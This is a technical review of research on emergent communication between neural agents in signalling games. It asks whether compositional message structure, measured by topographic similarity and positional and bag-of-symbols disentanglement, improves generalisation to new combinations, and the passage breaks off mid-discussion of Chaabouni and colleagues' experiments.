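# Does compositionality in emergent languages improve generalisation or task accuracy?

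## Signalling games and how the structure of a language is measured

An emergent language is a code that artificial neural networks develop during training to solve a shared task, without being given any words. One network, the sender, sees an input such as a picture or a list of properties and writes a short message. Another network, the receiver, must act on the message alone. The symbols mean nothing at first, and acquire a use only because some messages lead to success and others don't. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, give two reasons to study these languages. The languages may shed light on how human language evolved, and networks that can communicate with each other and with people should be more useful.

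Human languages are largely compositional. Someone who knows the words "blue" and "circle" understands "blue circle" at first hearing, because each word contributes the same meaning wherever it appears. Experiments have not settled whether an emergent language also needs this property to work on inputs left out of training. Some researchers find that compositional codes handle new inputs better, while others find codes with no visible structure that handle them just as well. Part of this disagreement is factual, but much of it comes from researchers using "compositional" to mean different things.

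### Lewis's game and its neural version

The philosopher David Lewis described the underlying game in his 1969 book *Convention*. The world is in one of several states. The sender knows which one and picks a signal from a fixed set. The receiver sees the signal but not the state, and chooses an act. Each state has exactly one right act, and the players win or lose together. If the sender uses a different signal for every state and the receiver answers each signal with the right act, Lewis called this a signalling system. Some other stable outcomes convey no information. The sender gives the same signal in every state, the receiver chooses the best act it can without knowing the state, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

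Lewis's signals have no parts, so the question of compositionality arises only once signals are strings of symbols and states are combinations of properties. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020) built about the simplest neural game of this kind in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, and later authors have reused it.

1. The input is a set of attributes, each with one value: colour red, shape circle. Chaabouni and colleagues varied the number of attributes from 2 to 4 and the number of values from 4 to 100. Two attributes with 100 values each make 10,000 possible inputs.
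2. The sender turns the input into a message of fixed length, symbol by symbol, from a fixed vocabulary. In training it draws each symbol at random from a probability distribution that it computes. In tests it takes the most probable symbol.
3. The receiver reads the whole message and outputs, for each attribute, a probability for every possible value.
4. The loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, is the average cross-entropy over the attributes: loss = −(1/K) × Σ log p(k). Here K is the number of attributes and p(k) is the probability that the receiver gave to the correct value of attribute k. A receiver that is certain and right has a loss of 0, and one that spreads its bets evenly over 100 values has a loss of log 100, about 4.6.

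The channel capacity is the number of distinct messages, which equals the vocabulary size raised to the power of the message length. It must be at least as large as the number of inputs, or some inputs would have to share a message.

Discrete symbols make this game harder to train. Neural networks normally learn by backpropagation, which calculates how a tiny change in each weight would change the loss (the gradient) and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. A symbol can't change by a tiny amount, so gradients don't pass through the message to the sender, as Auersperger and Pecina (2022) note in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*. *EGG* (2019), the software toolkit that Chaabouni and colleagues used, offers two solutions. REINFORCE has the sender try symbols at random and makes rewarded choices more likely. Gumbel-Softmax replaces the discrete choice of a symbol with a smooth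 approximation during training, so gradients can reach the sender.

Chaabouni and colleagues trained the sender with REINFORCE and the receiver with ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation could train both if the sender transmitted a vector of continuous numbers, but Lazaridou and Baroni observe that the sender and receiver would then amount to a single large network rather than two agents that have to understand each other.

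The game above is a reconstruction game, in which the receiver must reproduce the whole input. In a referential game, the receiver only has to pick the input out of a set of candidates. Lazaridou and Baroni describe a well-known version in which the sender sees two photographs, perhaps of a dog and a car, with one marked as the target. The sender sends one symbol, and the receiver, which sees both photographs in random order, chooses one of them. Anand, Chandrasekaran and Chaitanya (2026), in *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization*, treat the two games as ends of one scale. A referential game becomes a reconstruction game when the candidates include every possible object.

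Accuracy figures from different points on that scale are not comparable. In one of Anand and colleagues' games, the receiver chooses among 8 candidates drawn from a world of 4,096 objects, so a random guess is right one time in 8. If the receiver had to reconstruct the object in full, a random guess would be right one time in 4,096.

Referential games also leave more room for shortcuts. Lazaridou and Baroni describe an experiment in which agents trained on photographs from about 500 categories did nearly as well when the experimenters replaced the photographs with blobs of random noise. The agents' symbols didn't stand for categories like "dog" or "car", and more likely expressed some comparison of shallow visual properties between the two images. Chaabouni and colleagues chose reconstruction partly because the number and kind of wrong candidates influence the language that emerges.

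### Accuracy, generalisation and structure

The easiest thing to measure is task accuracy on the training inputs, meaning how often the receiver is right about inputs both agents have practised on. A pair of agents can reach 100% on this measure by memorising an arbitrary codebook.

Accuracy on new combinations is measured separately. The experimenter holds back some inputs, say blue circles, while keeping other blue things and other circles in training, and then tests whether the two agents can communicate about blue circles. Success on this test is called systematic generalisation. Chaabouni and colleagues held back a random tenth of all inputs and counted only runs that exceeded 99.9% accuracy on the rest.

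Structure, by contrast, is a property of the table that pairs inputs with messages, so anyone who has the table can compute it without running the receiver.

An early experiment shows how much the first two numbers can differ. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) used a world of 64 objects, each with a colour, a shape and a style. One agent saw the object, and the other had to find out two of its three attributes by asking. With 64 symbols available to each agent, the agents earned near-perfect rewards in training but succeeded on only 25.6% of the objects left out of training. The answering agent had mostly ignored the questions and given each object its own pairs of symbols, so it had no established pair for a new object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for the filled red triangle, and no part of either pair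 meant red.

Poor generalisation and a lack of structure occurred together in that case. In *Emergence of Compositional Language with Deep Generational Transmission*, Cogswell, Lu and colleagues (2019) treated the two as one thing. They trained a population of agents on a version of the same game and periodically replaced some of them with untrained agents, which had to learn the existing code. Accuracy on new combinations rose from 13% to 46% in the best configuration. They took this improvement as strong support for the claim that replacement makes languages more compositional.

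If codes are classed as compositional or not by whether they generalise, then compositional languages generalise better by definition. The argument is circular, because no experiment could find a non-compositional code that generalises.

If compositionality is defined by performance on held-out objects, the measurement also depends on which objects are held out. Cogswell and colleagues noticed that a random sample can reward a code that is only partly compositional, for instance one with a word for "red triangle" and another for "red and filled". They therefore built a harder test that withholds whole pairs of values, such as everything green and dotted. That is a better test of generalisation, but one code can score well on random held-out objects and badly on held-out pairs, and the definition would then give it two degrees of compositionality. Their 46% is still a valid result about generalisation.

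Lazaridou and Baroni point out that testing for compositionality with new combinations assumes that only compositionality could lead agents to succeed on them. Chaabouni and colleagues add that such a test gives no insight into how the agents succeed.

In cognitive science, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made the same inference from behaviour to structure in 1988. They argued that anyone who can understand "John loves Mary" can also understand "Mary loves John", and that structured mental representations explain why. In *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) criticise machine-learning benchmarks for invoking this argument about representations but testing only behaviour. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) also treats generalisation as behavioural, meaning success in new situations.

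We also can't safely infer generalisation from compositionality. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a system can have compositional representations without any systematic relations among the thoughts it can have. Testing whether structure in the messages brings generalisation therefore requires a measure of structure whose definition doesn't depend on generalisation.

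### Two codes for nine objects

To illustrate the measures, suppose each object has two attributes. Colour is red (0), green (1) or blue (2), and shape is circle (0), square (1) or triangle (2). Each message has two symbols from a vocabulary of three, so there are nine objects and nine possible messages.

Language A sends the colour and then the shape, (i1, i2). Language B sends the difference and then the sum, (i1 − i2, i1 + i2), both modulo 3, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 3 (so 4 becomes 1, and −1 becomes 2). Both languages come from *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, in which Kharitonov and Baroni (2020) trained receivers on the same two codes with 31 values per attribute.

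| Object | (i1, i2) | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 0, 0 | 00 | 00 |
| red square | 0, 1 | 01 | 21 |
| red triangle | 0, 2 | 02 | 12 |
| green circle | 1, 0 | 10 | 11 |
| green square | 1, 1 | 11 | 02 |
| green triangle | 1, 2 | 12 | 20 |
| blue circle | 2, 0 | 20 | 22 |
| blue square | 2, 1 | 21 | 10 |
| blue triangle | 2, 2 | 22 | 01 |

No message occurs twice in either column, so both languages are lossless, meaning that a receiver that knows the code can always recover the object. For B, the decoding rule is colour = 2 × (first + second) and shape = 2 × (second − first), again modulo 3. For the message 21, colour is 2 × (2 + 1) = 6, which is 0 modulo 3, or red. Shape is 2 × (1 − 2) = −2, which is 1 modulo 3, or square.

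If a receiver gets only the first symbol of a message and that symbol is 2, the object must be blue in language A. In language B, it could be the red square, the green triangle or the blue circle, so every colour and every shape is still possible. B is called entangled because the receiver needs both symbols to identify either the colour or the shape.

Training reward does not favour A. There are 9! = 362,880 ways to pair nine objects with nine messages, and all of these lossless codes earn a perfect score. Only 72 of them, or one in 5,040, work like A, because there are 2 ways to choose which position carries colour, 6 ways to match symbols to colours and 6 ways to match symbols to shapes.

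B could still be called compositional under the textbook definition, because it has a short rule. That definition says a language is compositional if the meaning of an expression is a function of the meanings of its parts and of the rules for combining them. Kharitonov and Baroni acknowledge that even their most opaque codes satisfy this definition, and conclude that it is too general to be useful here.

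Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, searches for the building blocks that come closest to reproducing the actual messages when put together by a stated combining rule. The remaining error is the score. He proves that if any combining rule is allowed and every input has its own description, some rule always reduces the error to zero. The evaluator therefore has to restrict the kind of rule in advance.

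Kharitonov and Baroni use a definition they call naive compositionality, in which each symbol refers to one element of the input, independently of the surrounding symbols. A has this property, but B does not. From here on, "compositional" is used in this sense. The definition leaves out much of natural language, where words often modify each other's meaning, but for inputs made up of colours and shapes it captures what most researchers in the field have been looking for.

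### Topographic similarity

The oldest of the three common measures asks whether similar meanings get similar messages. Topographic similarity, or topsim, is a rank correlation, and *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025) writes it out over all pairs of messages and meanings. In slightly different notation:

topsim = Spearman correlation of d(x, y) with D(m(x), m(y)), over all pairs of inputs x and y

Here d is a distance between two meanings, m(x) is the message for x, and D is a distance between two messages. Spearman's correlation replaces the distances with their ranks before correlating them. It is 1 when the two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

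Let d be the number of attributes on which two of the nine objects differ, and D the number of positions in which their messages differ. Both are Hamming distances, which *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) also uses for both objects and messages. Of the 36 pairs of objects, 18 differ in one attribute and 18 differ in both. Language A copies the attributes into the message, so d and D are always equal and topsim is 1.

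In B, more similar objects have less similar messages. The red circle and the red square differ in one attribute, but their messages, 00 and 21, differ in both places. The red circle and the green square differ in both attributes, but their messages, 00 and 02, differ in one place. All 36 pairs follow this pattern, so topsim is −1.

Language B has a topsim of −1 only in a world this small. For any odd number n of values, its topsim is −2/(n − 1), which is about −0.07 with 31 values. In a larger world, B therefore looks like noise rather than a mirror image of A.

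Topsim also depends on which distances are used, and *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication* (2025) notes that the measure places few restrictions on that choice. Chaabouni and colleagues compare messages by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. For two-symbol messages this gives the same figures as counting mismatches. The distance between meanings matters more. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (2026) uses Manhattan distance, which adds up the numerical gaps between values, so that 0 and 2 are further apart than 0 and 1. This makes sense for a property like weight, but using it for the nine objects lowers language A's score from 1 to 0.78, although its messages are unchanged. Topsim scores from different papers are therefore hard to compare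 unless the distances match.

A high topsim is also not evidence of generalisation by itself, because the formula includes no held-out inputs and no receiver. Authors still conflate the two. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026), for example, describes studies that use topsim to assess both the agents' generalisation and the structure of their languages.

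### Positional and bag-of-symbols disentanglement

Chaabouni and colleagues found topsim too vague about the kind of structure it detects, so they added two stricter scores, both based on entropy and mutual information.

The entropy of a symbol, H(s) = −Σ p log₂ p, measures in bits the uncertainty about its value before it is seen, where the p are the probabilities of its possible values. A position that always holds the same symbol has an entropy of 0, and one that holds three symbols equally often has an entropy of log₂ 3, about 1.58 bits. The mutual information between a symbol and an attribute, I(s; a) = H(s) − H(s | a), is how much knowing the attribute reduces that uncertainty. It equals the whole entropy if the attribute determines the symbol, and 0 if the two are independent.

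Positional disentanglement, or posdis, applies this to each place in the message:

posdis = (1/L) × Σ over positions s of [ I(s; a) − I(s; b) ] / H(s)

L is the message length. For each position, a is the attribute that the position carries the most information about, and b is the attribute it carries the second most information about. The numerator is large when a position carries much information about one attribute and little about any other. Dividing by the entropy puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1, and summing over the positions and multiplying by 1/L gives the average. Positions that never vary are left out.

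In language A, the first position has an entropy of 1.58 bits and carries 1.58 bits about colour and 0 about shape, so it scores 1. The second position does the same for shape, so posdis is 1. In language B, knowing that an object is red leaves the first symbol equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, and so does knowing that it is a square. Each position has zero mutual information with each attribute, so posdis is 0. The two symbols together still carry the full 1.58 bits about colour and 1.58 bits about shape.

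Posdis scores from different papers may also be based on different formulas. *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* divides by the larger mutual information, whereas Chaabouni and colleagues divide by the position's entropy. If a position has 2 bits of entropy and carries 0.2 bits about colour, none about shape, and is otherwise noise, it scores 0.1 under the original formula and almost 1 under the variant.

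Posdis takes for granted that a language uses order. It need not: "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats" mean the same. Bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or bosdis, ignores order and looks only at how often each symbol occurs:

bosdis = (1/V) × Σ over symbols v of [ I(n; a) − I(n; b) ] / H(n)

V is the vocabulary size, and n is the number of times symbol v appears in the message. The attributes a and b are again the best and second-best matches, now for the count n. *CtD* (2026), which still uses both scores, describes posdis as measuring whether words in specific positions map uniquely to concepts, and bosdis as measuring whether words do so regardless of position.

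Bosdis is 0 for both language A and language B. A uses the same three symbols for colours and shapes, so the red square (01) and the green circle (10) differ only in the order of their symbols, which bosdis ignores. The count of any symbol in A carries 0.47 bits about colour and the same amount about shape, so the difference is zero. If A used separate alphabets for colours and shapes, its bosdis would rise to 1, but the same change would leave B at 0.

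### When the scores disagree

Chaabouni and colleagues built three miniature languages to show that such disagreements aren't confined to odd cases. Each language gives each of 16 inputs (two attributes with four values each) its own three-symbol message, so no information is lost.

| Language | Topsim | Posdis | Bosdis |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (colour, then shape) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B (difference, then sum) | −1 | 0 | 0 |
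| Miniature 1: two positions for one attribute, one for the other | 0.82 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Miniature 2: mostly by position | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| Miniature 3: separate symbols for each attribute, shifting order | 0.75 | 0.43 | 1 |

Miniature 1 has perfect posdis because no position mixes the two attributes. Its topsim is less than perfect because changing the first attribute sometimes alters one symbol and sometimes two, a variation that has little to do with compositionality. The positional code that Anand and colleagues describe varies in the same way. It uses three binary symbols for each letter of an object, so changing one letter can flip one, two or three of them. Miniatures 2 and 3 have identical topsim but work quite differently.

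The measures are also only loosely related in languages that agents develop themselves. Across all of Chaabouni and colleagues' successful runs, the correlation was only 0.08 between topsim and posdis, 0.31 between posdis and bosdis, and 0.38 between topsim and bosdis. With that many runs, even 0.08 is statistically significant, but it is too weak to predict one score from the other.

The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. Auersperger and Pecina compared their own agent design with the standard one. Theirs averaged higher on posdis (0.71 against 0.32) and topsim (0.83 against 0.53), but the standard design averaged higher on bosdis (0.67 against 0.11), which ignores the order of symbols. Which design produces the more compositional language therefore depends on whether one thinks order should count.

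Chaabouni and colleagues found that topsim and bosdis both fall as channel capacity grows, although a measure of structure should not depend on how many spare messages the agents had available. They therefore looked for links between structure and generalisation only among runs with the same number of attributes, values and symbols and the same message length. A high score on any of the three measures is good evidence of structure, but a low score is weaker evidence that structure is missing because, as *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) argues, ordinary variation such as synonyms also lowers the scores.

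## The case that compositional languages generalise better

The expectation that compositional codes generalise better is older than neural emergent languages. Lazaridou and Baroni's 2020 review reports that the field sees compositionality as a precondition for generalising at scale, although it also cites early reports of languages that worked for new combinations without it. *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input* (Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual reason, which is that speakers with a finite dictionary and a finite set of rules for combining its words can in principle express infinitely many things.

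*Emergent Communication for Understanding Human Language Evolution* (2022) argues that people can't remember a separate word for every whole meaning. They describe something new by combining the labels they already have for its parts, and other speakers can understand the result. Auersperger and Pecina, who defend the position, add that parts are more useful to name than wholes. One would expect a language to have a word for water, but not for "water and the wind is blowing", because water turns up in many situations and matters for many tasks.

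### The counting argument

The argument depends on how many pairs of symbol and meaning the agents have to learn. Suppose objects have two attributes with 100 values each, which makes 10,000 objects. With a compositional code, the sender and receiver have to agree on a symbol for each value of each attribute, which takes 100 + 100 = 200 pairs, while a holistic code needs a separate message for each of the 10,000 objects.

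If a tenth of the objects are held back, the remaining 9,000 still show each value about 90 times. Agents with a compositional code have therefore practised all 200 pairs and can describe the missing 1,000 objects. Agents with a holistic code have practised only 9,000 pairs, from which the receiver can't work out what the other 1,000 messages mean. A learner that already knows which position carries which attribute can learn the whole compositional code from just 100 objects, if together they show every value once.

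In general, K attributes with n values each require K × n pairs in a compositional code and n^K in a holistic one:

| Attributes | Values of each | Compositional code | Holistic code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 100,000 |

The compositional code saves nothing in the smallest world. It saves something with 64 objects, but a neural network can easily memorise 64 messages, so training puts little pressure on the agents to find a compositional code.

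The arithmetic is beyond dispute, but what it implies for real agents depends on assumptions, including that meanings consist of independent parts and that the task depends on those parts. Auersperger and Pecina accept that a task may not depend on them. In a game where someone has picked the correct answer for each object arbitrarily, the answer for "blue circle" reveals nothing about the answer for "blue square". A receiver that gets one symbol for blue and one for circle then has to learn 10,000 answers one by one, and it will fail on new objects. If the sender's messages were already scrambled in the same arbitrary way, the receiver would only need to copy them. Auersperger and Pecina therefore agree with Kharitonov and Baroni that compositional codes are not special in isolation from the task, but they expect the tasks that living things face to depend on recurring parts.

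The argument also assumes that the learner uses the regularity when it is there. Auersperger and Pecina tested this by training receivers, without a sender, on a handwritten, perfectly compositional code. They used two attributes with 100 values each, and doubled some symbols so that messages varied in length. One value, 0, appeared in only three training objects: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). By the counting argument, that should be enough for the receiver to understand 0 in new combinations, because it has seen the symbol for 0 used for both attributes.

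The type of receiver that Chaabouni and colleagues had used was right about all the held-out objects made of ordinary values. On the other 196 objects containing a 0, it averaged only 44%, with large differences between runs. A receiver with an attention mechanism, which lets the network look back at individual symbols as it produces its output, averaged 100%. Shrinking the standard receiver's hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised its average from 44% to 81%. The messages were equally compositional in all three cases, so a compositional code makes generalisation possible without guaranteeing it. (Auersperger and Pecina also argue that structure is necessary on tests this hard, which is a stronger claim.)

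A less obvious weakness of the count is that it compares two extremes. *Compositional Languages Emerge in a Neural Iterated Learning Model* (2020) calls every unambiguous, non-compositional language "holistic". It counts the possible languages for a world of two colours and two shapes, with two-symbol messages and a two-symbol alphabet. Of the 256 languages, 8 are compositional, 16 are holistic and 232 are ambiguous. None of the 16 holistic languages is an arbitrary list. In each, one position names the colour or the shape, and the other separates, say, the red box and blue circle from the red circle and blue box. These are entangled languages with a short rule, like language B above. The counting argument gives no reason to expect them to generalise badly, because a learner that finds the rule doesn't have to memorise each message separately.

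### The early experiments

The dialogue game of Kottur and colleagues seemed to support the argument. The questioning agent had two rounds to find out two of a hidden object's attributes, each with four possible values, and the agents were tested on the 20% of objects left out of training. When each agent had 64 symbols, the agents memorised a codebook and scored 25.6% on the test.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to 3 symbols for questions, one per attribute, and 12 for answers, one per value. But the questioner used its first symbol to request both attributes, and its second symbol had no consistent meaning. The answerer combined its two replies to identify one of 16 possible pairs of values, so neither reply meant anything alone. Accuracy on held-out cases rose to 38.5%.

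Finally, they limited the answerer to 4 symbols and erased its memory between rounds. It could no longer tell the first round from the second, so it had to treat a question the same way in both. The agents then developed a compositional code, in which the questioner used Y to ask for shape, X for colour and Z for style, and the reply 1 to a colour question always meant blue. Accuracy on held-out cases reached 74.4%, while accuracy in training was 100% at all three stages.

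The trend fits the counting argument, but the experiment is small. A fifth of the 64 objects is about 13, and six possible questions about each make 78 test cases. The three percentages correspond to 20, 30 and 58 correct answers, so the six questions about a single object account for almost 8 percentage points. The last step also changed both the vocabulary and the memory, and either change could have affected generalisation other than through the language's structure.

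The detailed results fit the theory less well than the overall trend does. A receiver that didn't understand a new message would guess both values correctly about 6% of the time, and at least one of them about 44% of the time. The codebook agents managed 25.6% and 79.5%, so their codes can't have been completely arbitrary. The compositional agents still failed on a quarter of the cases. Kottur and colleagues found that the questions were usually right and the answers wrong, and suspected that the answerer's network had trouble taking in an unfamiliar combination of properties.

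Chaabouni and colleagues list this experiment among those that equate compositionality with success on unseen combinations. That is a little unfair, since Kottur and colleagues also wrote out what each symbol meant. But they had no graded measure of structure to compare with accuracy.

Lazaridou and colleagues represented 463 everyday concepts, such as cat, sofa and car, as lists of yes-or-no properties ("has a tail", "has wheels"). Each concept had on average 11 of the 573 possible properties. The receiver had to pick the right concept out of five, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The agents trained on 363 concepts and saw the other 100 only in the test. Lazaridou and colleagues also tested them on two sets of invented objects, called chimeras. They drew properties for one set according to how common each was in training, and gave every property the same chance in the other,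 which produces things like a square, red, furry, metallic object.

| Longest message | Distinct messages in training | Topsim | Training | New concepts | Chimeras, common properties | Chimeras, any properties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 symbols | 31 | 0.13 | 92.0% | 74.2% | 39.3% | 31.2% |
| 5 symbols | 293 | 0.16 | 98.2% | 76.8% | 40.5% | 32.2% |
| 10 symbols | 355 | 0.26 | 98.5% | 81.6% | 47.0% | 42.6% |

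Topsim and accuracy on new inputs rise together, but so do message length, the number of messages and training accuracy, and three settings aren't enough to separate their effects. The agents limited to two symbols also needed little composition to handle new concepts. Only 1% of their messages about these concepts hadn't been used in training, yet they still got 74.2% right, presumably because the message for a similar concept was often good enough to rule out four random alternatives. With ten symbols, 98% of the messages were new, but accuracy was only 7 points higher. The agents did much worse on the chimeras, which come closest to testing new combinations of familiar parts.

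In a second study, Lazaridou and colleagues showed agents images of single objects in eight colours and five shapes. They produced 100 images of each of the 40 combinations by varying the object's position and the colour of the floor. With 20 candidates, accuracy was almost identical on training and test images (93.7% and 93.6%). However, the researchers split the images into training and test sets and mention no held-out combinations, so a test image could show a blue sphere that the agents already knew from another position. The result therefore provides little evidence about systematic generalisation. The study does show that agents can do well with almost no structure in their messages. With two candidates, they used only 13 messages in total and scored 93.4% on the test images, with a topsim of 0.006.

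Lazaridou and colleagues concluded that structured languages are most likely to emerge when agents perceive the world as structured. This is relevant to the counting argument's assumption about independent parts, because agents shown an image have to find those parts themselves instead of receiving them as a list of properties.

### Composition through Decomposition

The strongest recent evidence for this position comes from agents that learn basic concepts first. Boaz Carmeli, Ron Meir and Yonatan Belinkov presented the method in *CtD* ("Composition through Decomposition") at a 2025 conference and posted the paper as a preprint in January 2026. They argue that agents must be able to break complex things into basic concepts before they can combine concepts into new descriptions.

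In their system, which is trained in two steps, the sender has a codebook of learned vectors that serve as its words. The sender's network turns its input into a vector, and the sender transmits the codebook words closest to that vector.

1. In the Decompose step, the sender sees 20 objects that share one concept, for example 20 blue things of different shapes. It averages their vectors and sends a single word. The receiver has to find a blue object among 20 distractors that aren't blue. A word for "circle" would be no help, because the sender's objects have only their colour in common.
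2. In the Compose step, the sender's 20 objects share a whole phrase, such as "red triangle". The sender now sends as many words as the phrase has concepts, in no particular order. No phrase appears in both the training set and the test set.

The loss is the sum of the task loss, which measures how badly the receiver chooses, and a codebook loss:

codebook loss = ‖sg[z] − w‖² + ‖z − sg[w]‖²

Here z is the sender's vector, w is the nearest word, and sg ("stop gradient") means training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term moves the word towards the vector, and the second moves the vector towards the word. Together they train the sender's network to produce vectors that cluster around a limited number of words.

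Carmeli and colleagues used five datasets:

- THING has 100,000 artificial objects with five attributes of ten values each, which the agents receive as lists of attributes. The phrases name all five values, with 25,024 phrases for training and 958 for testing.
- SHAPE has images of coloured shapes at different positions, with 17 concepts and four-concept phrases, 203 for training and 34 for testing.
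- MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, supplies images of two digits side by side (70 phrases for training, 15 for testing).
- COCO has photographs of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object, and two-object phrases (261 and 26).
- QRC contains the same information as THING, but as images of QR codes, in which no visible part of the image stands for "red" or "small".

They compared the full method with three systems trained only on the Compose step. One was the same codebook system, and the others used different kinds of discrete message: Gumbel-Softmax and quantised communication, which rounds continuous vectors to binary ones. To measure structure, they paired each word with one concept, chose the pairing that best fitted the messages, and scored the fit. This score, called concept best matching, is 1 when every concept has its own word. The table gives accuracy on unseen phrases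 followed by this score. Random guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

| System | THING | SHAPE | Digits | Photographs | QR codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook, Compose only | 25% / 0.25 | 26% / 0.47 | 41% / 0.58 | 63% / 0.58 | 98% / 0.17 |
| Codebook, Decompose only (zero-shot) | 100% / 1.00 | 81% / 1.00 | 89% / 0.96 | – | 48% / 0.52 |
| Codebook, both steps | 100% / 1.00 | 99% / 1.00 | 81% / 0.95 | 65% / 0.64 | 95% / 0.17 |
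| Gumbel-Softmax, Compose only | 99% / 0.23 | 23% / 0.55 | 36% / 0.81 | 44% / 0.54 | 77% / 0.17 |
| Quantised, Compose only | 93% / 0.23 | 41% / 0.56 | 29% / 0.64 | 57% / 0.64 | 97% / 0.17 |

The agents in the zero-shot row had only exchanged single words about single concepts. Without further training, they described five-attribute objects so well that the receiver always chose correctly. This illustrates the counting argument, since the agents learned 50 words and could then describe any of 100,000 objects. On the digits, the zero-shot agents did better than the agents trained in both steps, which Carmeli and colleagues attribute partly to the difficulty of reducing two losses at once.

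"Unseen" needs a qualification, because Carmeli and colleagues strictly separated the phrases for the Compose step but split the single-concept data at random. With 30,000 training samples of 20 objects each, the sender may well have processed most of the THING objects during the Decompose step, although it never had to describe them in full.

### Compositional messages or concept training?

In these results, concept training makes codebook agents generalise much better on three of the five datasets. It is harder to tell whether the compositional messages are responsible, because the training changes the messages and the agents together. According to Carmeli and colleagues, the codebook systems with and without the Decompose step differ only in how well the codebook is initialised. This allows a clean comparison of training methods, but poor initialisation can also disrupt training. On THING,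 the codebook loss failed to converge without concept training, so the 25% may reflect agents that never learned to communicate properly rather than agents that learned a holistic code. SHAPE is better evidence of a failure to generalise, because both losses fell at first and then the task loss on held-out data began to rise.

The Gumbel-Softmax agents' results are the hardest to reconcile with the claim that compositional structure produces the generalisation. Without concept training, these agents reached 99% accuracy on unseen THING phrases, although their words hardly matched the concepts. But if the 20 distractors are random objects, a receiver that learns only three of the five attributes from the message will choose correctly about 99% of the time, because few distractors share all three. High accuracy on this task therefore doesn't require a complete description, compositional or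 otherwise. The agents still had to convey that much about phrases they had not seen in training.

Concept training did not reliably help the other kinds of message. On THING, it lowered accuracy from 99% to 74% for Gumbel-Softmax and from 93% to 65% for quantised messages. Carmeli and colleagues conclude that the two-step method offers these systems no advantage on any dataset, but in their results for the digits, Gumbel-Softmax rose from 36% to 80%. The results probably differ because concept training helps only if the agents learn the concepts. In the Decompose step on THING, the Gumbel-Softmax agents used 15 words for 50 concepts and chose correctly only 35% of the time. On the digits, they used 9 words for 10 concepts and chose correctly 89% of the time. Quantised messages fit this explanation less well, since those agents learned the digits almost perfectly but improved only from 29%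 to 39%.

In the QR code experiment, the concepts were part of the meaning but not visible in the input. Without concept training, the codebook agents identified 98% of the unseen phrases. Their messages had no recognisable structure, and changing "ceramic" to "leather" in a five-concept phrase replaced all five words in the message. Concept training lowered accuracy to 95% and left the messages just as unstructured. The agents probably described low-level details of the image, which is enough to tell one QR code from 20 others.

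Where the method does work, it also relies on a lot of help. Someone has to sort the objects by shared concept before training, and Carmeli and colleagues acknowledge that this supervision steers the network towards the concepts the sorter has in mind. They also set the number of words equal to the number of concepts, and the length of the message equal to the length of the phrase. Accuracy and structure both declined when messages were longer or shorter. When the sender saw one object instead of a group in the Decompose step, the structure scores on THING fell almost to chance, while the codebook agents' accuracy barely changed.

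Structure and accuracy moved in opposite directions on the photographs. When the sender described a single photograph in the Compose step instead of 20 with the same two kinds of object, accuracy rose from 65% to 92% and the match between words and concepts fell from 0.64 to 0.36. A single photograph has many details unrelated to its label, and the agents could use any of them. On SHAPE, the same change lowered both accuracy (from 99% to 70%) and structure (from 1.00 to 0.88).

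## The case that generalisation does not need compositionality

Kottur and colleagues had to take away most of their agents' vocabulary and memory before the agents could describe new objects. Chaabouni and colleagues argue that researchers should try a larger set of possible inputs before concluding that agents need such restrictions. In their 2020 experiment, agents without these restrictions generalised almost perfectly once the set was large enough, and some did so with codes that were hardly compositional.

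### The experiment

Both agents in this reconstruction game are gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that process a message one symbol at a time and keep a running summary of it, here 500 numbers long. Chaabouni and colleagues varied the number of attributes and values to create eleven worlds of 25 to 10,000 objects. They tested each world with 13 to 15 combinations of vocabulary size (5 to 100 symbols) and message length (2 to 8 symbols). For each setting, they normally trained ten pairs of agents, each starting from different random weights.

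Each pair trained on 90% of the objects, and only pairs that exceeded 99.9% training accuracy counted, so a low test score reflects poor generalisation rather than unfinished training. This filter could also hide a link between structure and generalisation, because *Information Structure in Mappings* reports that the two correlate strongly early in training but stop correlating once languages generalise reliably.

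### Larger worlds produce better generalisation

Test accuracy rose steeply with the number of objects in the world, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. The combination of attributes and values that produced that number made no significant difference. For example, agents did about as well with two attributes of 100 values each as with four attributes of 10 values each, both of which make 10,000 objects.

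In a world of two attributes with ten values each, agents got none of the held-out objects right. Shrinking the networks from 500 units to 100 didn't help, so excess memory capacity is probably not the whole explanation. With 100 values per attribute, agents generalised well even with larger networks of two 500-unit layers. The dialogue game of Kottur and colleagues has 64 objects, fewer than the 100 in the world where these agents failed completely.

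A larger world also provides more training objects, which alone could explain the improvement. Chaabouni and colleagues therefore sampled 10,000 objects from worlds of three sizes, with two attributes each, and again trained on 90% of the sample. The average number of training objects that show a given value can be calculated from these figures.

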